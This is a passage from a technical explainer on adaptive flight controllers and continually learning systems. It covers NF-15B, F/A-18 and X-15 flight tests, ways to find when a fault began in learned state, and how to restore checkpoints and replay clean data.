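Results were worse when the engineers locked the left stabilator, which made the aircraft lopsided. They locked it at its trim position (where it would sit in steady flight) or 2 or 4 degrees from it. This table gives the fine-tracking ratings from Bomben and colleagues, with the PIO rating in brackets. Where a pilot scored pitch and roll separately, pitch comes first.

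| Task and pilot | Stabilator locked at | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation, A | Trim | 3 (3) | 3 (4, then 3) |
| Formation, A | −2° | 3 (2) | 2 (1) |
| Formation, A | −4° | 3 (2) | 3 (2) |
| Formation, B | Trim | 4 (4) | 4 / 7 (2 / 4) |
| Formation, B | −2° | 3 (2) | 4 / 7 (2 / 5) |
| Formation, B | −4° | 3 (2) | 4 / 4 (2 / 2) |
| 3 g turn, A | Trim | 4 (2) | 4 (3) |
| 3 g turn, A | −4° | 4 (4) | 5 (4) |
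| 3 g turn, B | Trim | 4 / 5 (2 / 2) | 3 to 5 / 4.5 (5 / 1) |
| 3 g turn, B | −2° | 2.5 / 3 (2 / 2) | 6 / 6 (4 / 2) |

The network helped in some of these tests and made things worse in others. With the stabilator locked at trim, Pilot A found it easier to move onto the target in the 3 g turn, and the score for that task improved from 5 to 3. With the stabilator locked at −4 degrees, Pilot A's fine-tracking score improved from 5 to 3 when the pilot flew some training manoeuvres beforehand. But Pilot B found that the aircraft had a new tendency to oscillate in roll during formation flight and in pitch during the turns.

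Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, traced the roll problem mainly to one weight, which fed the aircraft's roll motion into the pitch command. They put the weights from one of Pilot B's flights into a computer model and set that weight to zero. The roll response became normal again, but sideways stick movements disturbed the pitch more, because the weight had also been reducing that disturbance.

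In the model, changing a different weight from −0.15 to −0.50 fixed the roll response with no apparent drawback. The network never made this change in flight because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation. So the network needed more learning in roll, which erasing what it had learned about pitch would not have provided.

The pilots were learning too. With the network off, Pilot A rated the trim failure 6 and 5 at first, and 3 both times on a later flight. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that during formation flight the pilot was unconsciously moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. This learning makes the comparison between network on and network off less reliable, because the pilots usually flew each failure without the network first and so had more practice by the time they flew it with the network on. It may also make a reset harder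 to handle, since a pilot used to the adapted aircraft would suddenly be flying one that responds differently.

The engineers would not risk a stabilator failure larger than 4 degrees in case the system disengaged. At 4 degrees, the correction moved the working stabilator from 3.4 to 6.4 degrees and the two ailerons from about zero to 5.9 and −5.2 degrees. Returning to the baseline would also have released the locked stabilator, so erasing the weights alone would probably have caused a smaller jolt. Still, the team treated the sudden loss of an adapted configuration as a hazard in itself.

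### Simpler controllers on the F/A-18

The review *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that the NF-15B programme exposed complicated design problems and unpredictable behaviour in unexpected faults. NASA responded in 2009 with a project on adaptive controllers that would be easier to understand and check. Certification was part of the motive. The US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive controller for commercial aircraft when Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues wrote *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*.

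The project flew three designs on a modified F/A-18 fighter. The simplest had, in effect, one learned number for pitch and one for roll. The second had the same numbers but a more cautious learning rule. The third added a number per axis to counter outside disturbances.

One simulated failure made sideways stick movements disturb the pitch. With the third design, all three pilots gave the same fine-tracking ratings as for the healthy aircraft. Schaefer and colleagues also plotted how much pitch correction one pilot added for a given sideways input. The third design cut this nearly in half, and after a reset the pilot would have to make up the difference. With a locked stabilator, the benefit was less clear because the tracking error fell but the ratings did not consistently improve.

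The closest thing to a mid-air erasure happened by accident. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, describe tests with a failure that reversed the aircraft's natural resistance to rolling, so that a roll tended to build up by itself. The second design had learned the right correction. Its rule for the roll parameter θ, leaving out constants and a damping term, was

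dθ/dt = e · p / (1 + N · p²)

where p is the roll rate, e is the roll-rate error, and N sets how strongly the rule slows learning during fast rolls. If the failure causes the error, e and p vary together and θ moves towards the right value. But the aircraft had flown into the swirling air behind its leader's wingtip, which pushed it steadily to one side. This gave e a constant offset that had nothing to do with the failure, so θ now moved whenever the aircraft rolled, and moved most when it rolled slowly.

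One roll drove θ from its correct value to about zero, which brought back the failure's effect. About two seconds later, another roll drove θ to the opposite of its correct value. This roughly doubled the failure's effect, and the aircraft went into a severe pilot-induced oscillation. The pilot repeated the task and completed it, perhaps by flying more gently. Hanson and colleagues suggest filtering steady signals out of the roll learning, as this had already worked in pitch.

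This case differs from a deliberate reset because θ did not stop at zero. It still shows that an aircraft can lose a correct adaptation within seconds, while the damage remains and the pilot is in the middle of a task. A saved copy would have been useful, since θ had been correct only moments earlier.

### How long relearning takes

A reset would matter less if the controller could relearn quickly. Bomben and colleagues report that Pilot A, flying the NF-15B in formation with one stabilator failure, noticed a clear improvement after the first 30 seconds, and that this matched a change in the weights. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the weights settled after about a minute in a typical flight of this kind.

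Researchers at the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology tested relearning from nothing in 21 trials on a Cessna Citation II business jet in 2022 and 2023 (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024, *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*). The controller began each trial with no model of the aircraft and no training, and the team reset its parameters after each one.

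For the first 20 to 25 seconds, the controller moved the control surfaces in set patterns, without correcting the aircraft's motion, and used the response to estimate a model of how the aircraft behaved. It then used this model to learn a control policy for following commands. In the first ten trials, the controller learned the model, learned the policy and was tested in separate stages, with its parameters fixed during the test. Five of these trials failed. In two of the failures, the model had the wrong sign, so it would predict that a control surface would turn the aircraft in the opposite direction to the real one.

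The controller kept learning throughout the other 11 trials, all of which succeeded. This doesn't prove that continuous learning is more reliable, because the team had used the earlier trials to find suitable test signals and learning times. The controller also worked with the landing gear lowered and the flaps extended, though its tracking oscillated slightly when the flaps were fully out. The crew made each change and trimmed the aircraft before starting the controller, so it learned each configuration from scratch and didn't have to adapt to a change while running.

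The Citation could safely take those 20 seconds because it was undamaged, in steady flight and following automatic commands in one axis at a time. A damaged aircraft might not have that much time. An uncorrected disturbance that doubled every two seconds would be about a thousand times larger after 20 seconds. The test movements that speed up learning would also disturb an aircraft that had little margin left.

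Newer designs may relearn faster or more safely, but simulations are weaker evidence of this than flight tests. *Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities* (2026), for example, reports Level 1 flight qualities in simulations with gusts, turbulence and weakened actuators. In flight, the NF-15B's canard failures were milder than its simulator had predicted, and another aircraft's wake made the F/A-18 lose its roll correction.

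### Erasing, holding or continuing

An operator who distrusts an adapted controller in flight can erase the learned weights, hold them at their current values or let learning continue. The evidence below on each option is for a canard multiplier of −1.5.

| Choice | Effect on stability | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Erase | Margins fall towards 1.7 dB and 17.4° | A jolt, then a period with little margin |
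| Hold the first adapted weights | About 5.0 dB and 46.3° | Learned errors stay, and new damage goes uncorrected |
| Continue | Closer tracking, but less margin at high frequencies | The loop gain keeps rising |

The figures are more direct evidence for holding the learned weights fixed than for letting learning continue. Bosworth calculated the adapted margins with the weights fixed at their average over the frequency sweep, so 46.3 degrees is the phase margin of a controller that has learned and then stopped learning. The result still depends on the model, because the pilots never flew with the weights held this way.

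Erasing the network's weights causes an immediate loss of correction that the margins don't measure. The NF-15B's controller accumulated past error to remove steady offsets, and the network's bias term gradually took over this function. Suppose a damaged aircraft needs a steady 4-degree correction and the network supplies 3 degrees of it. Erasing the weights removes those 3 degrees at once, and the conventional part of the controller needs time to rebuild them. Shrinking the weights over several seconds would make the change less abrupt, but the aircraft would still end up with the smaller margins.

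Holding the learned values would have preserved the weight that caused Pilot B's roll oscillations. On the F/A-18, holding them before the aircraft flew into the wake would have kept the correct roll parameter, but holding them just afterward would have kept the parameter without its correction. For a mild failure, such as a multiplier of −0.5, erasing them reduces the margin only slightly and may be simpler.

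Resetting makes sense once the aircraft has landed and mechanics have repaired it. The learned weights then correct for damage that no longer exists, so keeping them for the next flight would introduce a fault.

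## Finding when the fault began and whether learning caused it

A broken sensor or a bad software release can make a learning system misbehave even when its learned state is sound. Rolling back that state would then discard useful adaptation without fixing the fault. Before choosing a repair, engineers need to know whether learning caused the fault, when it began, and which data introduced it.

### Comparing live, frozen and old copies

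Engineers can test whether learning caused the fault by running three copies of the system on the same recorded inputs. The live copy starts from the state the system held when the recording began and continues to learn. The frozen copy starts from the same state but doesn't learn. The old copy is a checkpoint from before the fault, also frozen. All three run on the current software, so a code change can't explain a difference between them. None of them may write to memory that users depend on.

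| Live | Frozen | Old | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | Good | The system learned the fault after the checkpoint | Repair or roll back the learned state |
| Bad | Good | Good | Learning during the recording does the damage | Freeze, then fix the data or learning rule |
| Bad | Good | Bad | New learning is destroying a useful adaptation | Freeze and keep the current state |
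| Good | Bad | Bad | The world changed and learning is catching up | Let learning continue |
| Good | Bad | Good | Learning is already undoing earlier damage | Let it continue, with limits |
| Good | Good | Bad | Recent learning is useful | Keep it, and look elsewhere for the fault |
| Bad | Bad | Bad | The fault is outside the learned state, predates the checkpoint, or is a change no copy has adapted to | Check sensors and code, then try an older checkpoint |
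| Good | Good | Good | The recording doesn't reproduce the fault | Collect more recordings |

Real results are rarely this clean, because a single score can mix damage with useful adaptation. In the two-number example, the correct values on day 75 are (1.5, 0.4). The current state, (1.7, 1.0), has an error of 0.40, and the checkpoint from day 59, (1.0, 0.4), has an error of 0.25. Restoring the whole checkpoint would lower the total error but discard a useful change in *a*. A test that depends only on *a* gives an error of 0.04 for the current state and 0.25 for the checkpoint, while a test that depends only on *b* gives 0.36 for the current state and 0 for the checkpoint. Engineers who can run both tests can see that they should keep the new *a* and restore the old *b*.

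Recorded inputs are also less useful when a system's outputs affect what it senses next. Given the same readings, an old copy of a flight controller would have moved the control surfaces differently, and the aircraft would then have produced different readings. Replay shows which command each copy computes, but engineers need a simulator, like the model that Bosworth and Williams-Hayes used for Pilot B's flight, to find out how the aircraft would respond. Similarly, a recommender's logs contain no clicks on videos that only the old copy would have shown.

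### Dating the onset

If the fault is in the learned state, testing the saved checkpoints can show when it arrived. Suppose there are 64 daily checkpoints and the latest is known to be faulty, so the first faulty one could be any of the 64. If the fault stays once it has arrived, testing the middle remaining candidate halves the possibilities each time, and six tests are enough because 2⁶ = 64.

Suppose the first faulty checkpoint is number 41. The engineers test number 32, which passes, so the fault began later. Number 48 fails, 40 passes, and 44, 42 and 41 fail. The fault therefore began between the saves on days 40 and 41, which leaves the engineers one day of data to examine. The search can go back only as far as the oldest checkpoint, which is one reason to decide carefully how long to keep checkpoints.

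Noisy tests can lead this search to the wrong checkpoint. If each test has a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer, the chance that all six are right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Suppose number 48 passes by mistake. The engineers then search only 49 to 64, where every checkpoint fails, and conclude that the fault began at 49. The remaining results don't reveal the mistake. Running each test three times and taking the majority result raises the chance of a correct search to about 96%, but requires 18 tests. This works only if the repeats use fresh inputs, because repeating a test on the same unrepresentative inputs would repeat the error. Retesting the last good checkpoint and the first bad one at the end adds a further check with little extra work.

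If a fault is intermittent, one clean trial is weak evidence that a checkpoint is sound. When a faulty checkpoint misbehaves in only one trial out of five, it takes 14 clean trials in a row to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%. Worse, the fault may actually disappear from the learned state and later return, as in the bursting described earlier. If checkpoints 20 to 25 and 41 to 64 are faulty, the search above still finds 41 and misses the earlier episode. Testing every fourth checkpoint would catch that episode and takes 16 tests.

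Plotting the parameters can work better than a pass-or-fail test. In the earlier example of drift, the correct value of *p* was 0.5, and the controller became unstable when *p* passed 1.5. Plotting *p* across a series of checkpoints would show it moving long before the controller oscillated.

The test must also distinguish a faulty checkpoint from an outdated one, because an old checkpoint may fail on today's inputs only because the world has changed. In the two-number example, a pass threshold of 0.1 on total error would fail the day-59 checkpoint, which contains no fault, and the search would place the onset too early. Testing *b* alone would avoid this error.

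### Detecting a change in a stream

Many systems also record something continuously, such as tracking error, click rate or the size of a weight. Change-detection methods look for the moment when such a stream stopped behaving normally. One of the oldest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total S:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k)

Here x is the latest reading, scaled so that normal readings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and k is an allowance that pulls the total S back towards zero. The method raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h. With k = 0.5, a fault that shifts the average reading to 1 makes S climb by about 0.5 per reading. A second total, with the signs reversed, catches downward shifts.

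A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and slower detection. These are approximate averages for hourly readings that vary independently, with k = 0.5:

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Delay for a shift of 1 | Delay for a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 days | 8 hours | 27 hours |
| 5 | 19 days | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 8 | 400 days | 16 hours | 84 hours |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 makes false alarms nearly 60 times rarer. It doubles the detection delay for the larger shift and triples it for the smaller one, to three and a half days, during which the system keeps learning from bad data. False alarms usually come more often than the table shows, because real readings are less independent than the calculation assumes. An hour of rough air, for example, affects many readings in a row.

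The alarm comes after the change begins, so the last date when the total was zero is a better estimate of the starting point. Engineers can start the checkpoint search around that date.

CUSUM can detect a fault only if the fault shows up in the data stream it monitors. A detector monitoring tracking error for a rise would have missed the NF-15B's shrinking stability margin in the second frequency sweep. A detector monitoring the weights might have caught it, but would also have raised alarms over useful adaptation.

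### Tracing the fault to its data

Once engineers have narrowed down when the fault began to a single day, any of the records the system learned from that day may have caused it, and there may be millions. Engineers can test a record by training again without it and seeing whether the fault disappears. Doing this separately for each record takes too much computation, so researchers use gradients to estimate how removing a record would affect the fault.

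Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Let L(z) be the model's loss on a training record z, and let q be an example of the faulty behaviour, so that L(q) is low when the model reproduces the fault. If the model has reached the minimum of its average loss over n records, removing z changes L(q) by about

(1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. A large positive result means that the model would be less likely to reproduce the fault without z.

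Suppose, for example, that a model with one parameter estimates the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, using half the squared error as its loss. It learns the value 4, and H is 1. The gradient for the record 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing this record will change the estimate by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. The true average of the other three is 2. The formula predicts the right direction but underestimates the change because it treats the removal as very small, but here it removes a quarter of the data.

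In a large network, H is too big to compute or invert, so researchers approximate it. A continually learning system may also never reach a minimum, and the formula doesn't account for the order in which records arrived.

Gradient tracing follows the training itself. When a system takes a step of size η on record z, the loss on q falls by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. Adding this up over the steps t at which the system used z gives a score:

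score(z, q) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(q, θₜ)

Pruthi and colleagues published this method in 2020 as TracIn, which approximates the sum from a handful of saved checkpoints. It suits continual learning better because it doesn't need a finished model. But it counts only the direct effect of each step and leaves out how bad data changes what the system learns from later good data.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2025), Li and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating H, uncertain convergence and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in the parameters doesn't reliably correspond to a change in what the model does. Chang and colleagues (2025) scaled a gradient method to a language model with 8 billion parameters. It was better than ordinary text search at finding passages that influenced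 the model's answer, but worse at finding passages that stated a given fact. Searching the logs for text that resembles the fault may therefore miss the records that caused it.

Ilyas and Engstrom had more success in 2025 with MAGIC, a method that differentiates through the whole training run. In their experiments, it predicted the effect of removing data very accurately. However, it requires a training run that engineers can repeat exactly, and few live systems record enough to make that possible. For most operators, attribution scores are most useful for making a shortlist of suspect data, which they can check by training from an earlier checkpoint without that data.

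If a few records from one sensor or account dominate the scores, corrupted data is likely. If millions of ordinary records each contribute a little, the objective may be at fault, as it was when Cursor's reward favoured broken tool calls. Deleting records would then achieve nothing, because the system would learn the same behaviour from the next batch.

### The loss of X-15-3

People can disagree about whether adaptation caused a failure even after years of investigation. On 15 November 1967, the third X-15 broke up during descent, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

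Control surfaces have a strong effect in dense air and almost none at the edge of space, so the X-15 needed very different gains at different points in a flight. Its MH-96 controller, built by Honeywell, found them without measuring the air. It raised the gain until the control loop was on the verge of oscillating, and tried to hold it there, at what engineers called the critical gain. A filter picked out movement near the frequency at which the loop would start to oscillate. The controller then compared the size of that movement with a fixed level:

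y = |filtered control output| − k_set

The controller lowered the gain when y was positive and raised it when y was negative. Its learned state was little more than three gains, one each for pitch, roll and yaw.

The method worked well for most of 65 flights. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the high gain damped unwanted motion early in re-entry, before the air grew dense, while the fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s usually left some of it. But the filter could not distinguish between causes of surface movement. Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* explains that turbulence, electrical noise or the pilot's stick movements could resemble the start of an oscillation and push the gain too low. A large, slow command could instead saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillation, so that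 the gain rose past the critical value and the loop became unstable.

Both errors occurred on the last flight. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 drops from its B-52 carrier aircraft |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system |
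| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre and exceeds the intended angles, and the nose starts drifting right |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
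| 10:34:37 | The control surfaces begin to oscillate at their maximum speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

Thompson and Welsh, of NASA's Flight Research Center, had the recorded gains. Electrical noise repeatedly drove them down during the climb and the flight above the atmosphere. That would have mattered little in dense air, but the X-15 also used the average gain to arm its automatic control rockets, which switched on at the 90% level and off at 60%. The low gains therefore kept the rockets off for most of the time when the aircraft needed them, and no cockpit indicator showed Adams that they were off. When he took manual control, he apparently misread a display and turned the aircraft further off course, which the automatic rockets would have resisted.

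During the spin, large commands and fast rotation hid the signal that normally reduced the gain, and all three gains rose to their maximum. As the aircraft fell into denser air, the pitch gain did not drop as it should have. The tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees at 26 degrees per second, completing a full cycle about every 1.5 seconds. The X-15 used the same surfaces for pitch and roll, so Adams lost effective control of both.

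### Three views of the controller's part

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, look for the cause in how the MH-96 interacted with the aircraft's dynamics. Their 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describes a simulation of the flight. They reconstructed the events from radio transcripts and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, then dived and spun, and its adaptive gain system began to oscillate. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

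Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that had a proof of stability, and the simulated aircraft completed the flight. The simulation can't support their conclusion that such a controller would have brought every X-15 flight home safely. It shows that the new controller survives the failure they assumed, but the recorded gains point to a different sequence, in which noise lowered the gains and disarmed the control rockets. Their model had no control rockets and used a simple automatic controller in place of the pilot. The new controller also measured more of the aircraft's motion and had a better underlying fixed controller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. Running the MH-96 again with its gains fixed would have been a more direct test.

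NASA's review looked at the whole system. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, used reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the adaptive controller. Barshi and colleagues say the underlying cause was that managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment, and the immediate cause was that neither the aircraft nor ground control alerted Adams to the danger. They list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. They also conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control.

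A 2017 analysis in the *Journal of Aircraft*, by Orr and Dennehy, found that the adaptation dynamics were not a causal factor. This seems to contradict the claim that the adaptive controller shook the aircraft apart, but a controller can cause an oscillation without its adaptation causing it. NASA (2015) reports that the reviewers studied the oscillation with describing functions, a technique that predates modern simulation. It replaces a nonlinear part, such as an actuator with a maximum speed, with the amplification N that it applies to a wave of a given size and frequency. If G is the response of the rest of the loop, an oscillation can sustain itself where

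N · G = −1

because the wave then returns from its trip around the loop unchanged. Engineers can do this calculation with the gain held constant. If a solution exists, the loop can oscillate even when nothing is adapting.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as adaptation, and comparing copies of the MH-96 helps to separate the possibilities. A copy frozen at maximum gain would probably have oscillated in the dive too, in which case the continuing adjustment was not the cause at that moment. According to Thompson and Welsh's account, a copy with a suitably low gain should not have oscillated, so the gain set by the earlier adjustment still mattered. This supports the 2017 finding about the oscillation itself, but the gain changer still contributed to the conditions in which it began.

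| Account | Main evidence or assumption | Remedy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Welsh | Recorded gains, with the controller misled by noise and saturation | An all-electric stick, faster actuators or separate pitch and roll surfaces; fixed gains where they are good enough |
| Dydek and colleagues | One tail surface loses 80% of its effect | An adaptive controller with a proof of stability |
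| Barshi and colleagues | Reconstructed timeline of the aircraft, pilot and ground control | Test experiments before flight, abort after malfunctions, and disengage the MH-96 in manual flight |
| Orr and Dennehy | Analysis of the final oscillation | Correct the loop that can oscillate, since a new adaptation rule alone would not |

Restoring an earlier gain could have helped or harmed, depending on when it was done. In the dive, a low gain from the climb would have been safer than the maximum. Thompson and Welsh report that the X-15 handled acceptably in the atmosphere even at minimum gain. Two minutes earlier, above most of the atmosphere, the same low gain kept the control rockets off.

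## Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the good data

Once engineers know roughly when a fault entered the learned state, they can restore a checkpoint from before then. Rollback is attractive because the system has already run in that state, so its behaviour is partly known. Engineers can then train the restored checkpoint on the later data, leaving out the suspect records. This filtered replay can recover much of the useful adaptation that rollback discards.

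A full repair goes in this order:

1. Save a copy of the current, faulty state, and suspend the automatic deletion of old checkpoints and logs. The faulty state still contains useful adaptations, and the rollback may turn out to be a mistake.
2. Choose the latest checkpoint that passes the tests for the fault.
3. Restore every part of the learned state from that checkpoint, on a copy of the system that serves nobody.
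4. Test the copy under present conditions, next to the faulty state.
5. Replay the later data in its original order, leaving out the suspect records, and test again.

Engineers can put the restored checkpoint into service after step 4 if it works better without replay than the frozen system does. Otherwise, they can wait until after step 5.

### When rollback beats freezing

In the two-number example, rolling back leaves less error than freezing. Freezing on day 75 leaves an error of 0.40, while restoring the checkpoint from day 59 leaves 0.25, all of it because *a* is too low by 0.5.

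Rollback leaves a smaller error than freezing only because the correct value of *a* hasn't changed much since the checkpoint. If it has risen by d, rollback leaves an error of d². Freezing leaves an error of 0.40 whatever d is, because the system had learned the whole change before the freeze. The two errors are equal when d = √0.40, or about 0.63. If *a* had risen by 0.8, rollback would have left an error of 0.64, and freezing would have been better.

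Replay changes the comparison because it reduces the error in *a*. Suppose each clean record closes a tenth of the gap between *a* and its correct value. After n records, the remaining error is d² × 0.81ⁿ. Here n counts only records from day 65 onwards, because earlier ones still reflect the old value.

| Clean records replayed | Error if *a* moved by 0.5 | Error if *a* moved by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
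| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.087 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.015 |

Even in the right-hand column, where plain rollback is much worse than freezing, five records are enough to bring the error below 0.40. So an operator might reasonably keep the frozen system running while engineers restore a copy and replay the good data on it.

The filter doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose one replayed record in ten still carries the sensor fault and pulls the state towards a point offset by (0.2, 0.6) from the correct values. The error then settles at about 0.006 on average. But a filter that removes too much can leave a much larger error. If engineers throw out every record since day 60 to be safe, they are back to plain rollback and its error of 0.25.

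### Restoring every part together

A complete checkpoint is much bigger than the model. Most language models train with an optimizer from the Adam family, which keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, of recent gradients, and v, of their squares. Each update moves the parameter by the learning rate times m/√v. A typical setup stores a 16-bit copy of each parameter for running the model (2 bytes), a 32-bit copy for training (4 bytes) and the two averages (8 bytes). The total is 14 bytes per parameter, seven times the size of the 16-bit copy alone. *LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool for making checkpoints smaller, also says a checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this is 112 gigabytes instead of 16, which makes it tempting to save only the weights.

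*When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (Mitra, 2026) measured the effect of discarding the optimizer variables by repeatedly interrupting training. A small language model whose full state was restored, including its place in the learning-rate schedule, performed exactly as well as one trained without a break. Discarding the optimizer variables at each interruption raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from about 24.9 to 25.6 when the interruptions were short and frequent. With longer gaps, the rise was about 0.3. An image classifier lost 0.57 percentage points of accuracy, not much more than the variation between runs. These modest losses come from restarting the optimizer's averages at zero.

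Combining old weights with the *current* averages can do more harm. *COPUS* (2026), a study of batch sizes in language-model training, describes a related mismatch that occurs when engineers increase the batch size. The learning rate rises with it, but v still reflects the earlier gradients, so the updates are too large for a few steps and the training loss spikes.

A rollback can produce the same effect if it restores the weights but not v. Suppose gradients had fallen to about 0.1 by day 75, so v is 0.01. Engineers restore the weights from day 59, where the gradients are 1, but leave v unchanged. With Adam's usual settings, and m starting from zero, the updates grow to about five times their proper size within 20 steps. They are still about three times too large after 100 steps, because v averages over roughly the last thousand. Updates this large may damage the restored weights.

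Restoring the weights without the normalising statistics causes errors even if the system never trains again. Many networks subtract a running average from each input and divide the result by a running measure of spread. Suppose a sensor had an average of 10 and a spread of 2 on day 59, and the fault has since raised the stored average to 16. A reading of 12 should enter the network as (12 − 10)/2 = +1. With the current average it enters as (12 − 16)/2 = −2, so the restored weights treat a high reading as a low one. If the sensor's true average has also changed, the day-59 statistics will be wrong too, but they will still match the weights. Mitra tested this by shifting the data between sessions, and restoring everything still did better than methods designed to help the statistics readapt.

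Training on a replay buffer after a rollback can reintroduce the fault. If a fifth of the stored examples date from the faulty period, and each training batch of 100 takes half its examples from the buffer, then 10 bad examples enter every batch. The system looks normal on the day of the rollback, and the fault returns over the following days.

The rollback must also restore an agent's memory, or at least remove its suspect entries, because the restored model will follow a poisoned note as readily as the faulty one did. Notes in a database are easy to remove one at a time. But some language models compress their input into a single running state, and *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) explains that the records in such a state can't be edited as separate rows. The paper's reference method is to return to a saved state and process the input again without the unwanted record.

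The fault monitor also keeps statistics. If its baseline for normal behavior comes from two weeks of faulty operation, it may raise an alarm over the healthy system after the rollback. Rolling back a large model is also harder because the model is spread over many servers, and operators sometimes restore only those that failed.

### Testing the restored copy

The checkpoint was sound on day 59, but it has never run under the conditions of day 75. It may also depend on a tool or data format that has changed since. Testing it on recorded inputs can reveal some of these problems, and a cautious trial in real use can reveal more.

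In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) built such a trial into a system that maintains prediction models as their data changes. After a retrain, the new model handles a fifth of incoming cases. If it does well, it handles all of them for a while, and the old model keeps making predictions for comparison. The system returns to the old model if the new one is clearly worse, does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or receives inputs that look corrupted. A rollback also resets the drift detector. Engineers could put a restored checkpoint through the same two stages.

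When the system can retrain after a rollback depends on the reason for the rollback. If the cause was corrupted inputs, the system blocks all retraining until it has seen 200 clean inputs in a row or a time limit expires, because training on a broken feed would bring the fault back. If the cause was a poor retrain, the block is looser, and a severe drop in accuracy can lift it early.

Such caution does not always improve performance. Sadeghian and colleagues ran their system on 13 data streams and scored it by correct predictions minus a penalty for its interventions. When the penalty for a retrain was no larger than that for one wrong prediction, switching off the trial, and with it the rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13. On a stream of airline records with subtle corruption, the system rolled back after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, but it still scored about 25,800 lower,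 over some 539,000 records, than one that retrained whenever it detected a change. The system with rollback had trained on fewer labelled examples, and staged trials generally rejected many new models that would have helped.

Caution worked better when retraining counted heavily in the score. On forest-cover data, for example, the full system beat three simpler policies (retraining on detection, retraining on a timetable and doing nothing) when one retrain counted as much as roughly 150 to 1,700 wrong predictions. The score also treats all mistakes alike, so it is a poor guide to systems in which one mistake can be a disaster. The rollbacks went back only one version, a much smaller step than returning to a state from weeks ago.

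### Replaying the later data

Engineers have long skipped bad data when training language models. When Google's PaLM had about 20 loss spikes, its engineers returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data around it. When they trained on the same data from a different checkpoint, no spike appeared. A record may therefore do harm only in combination with a particular learned state, and going back further may work even when removing the record seems to be the answer. Engineers still commonly return to earlier checkpoints. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes the training of a 375-billion-parameter model, reports that 69% of the loss spikes in the first phase happened on stretches of training that the engineers later abandoned for an earlier checkpoint.

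*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows how to replay training exactly. During the original run, the system logs which records were in each small batch, the random seed, the learning rate and the step number. To remove some records, it loads the latest checkpoint saved before any of them were used and repeats the logged steps. It replaces each removed record with a zero-weight dummy so that the other records keep their original positions. If every record in an update was removed, the system skips that update.

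In tests on three language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the replayed weights and optimizer variables matched a separate reference run bit for bit. Closing up the gaps left by the removed records produced different weights, though not necessarily worse ones. Most operators don't need an exact match, but exact replay lets engineers check the log by first replaying it with nothing removed. If this fails to reproduce the current state, the log is missing something that influenced the learning, and they should find out what before trusting a filtered replay.

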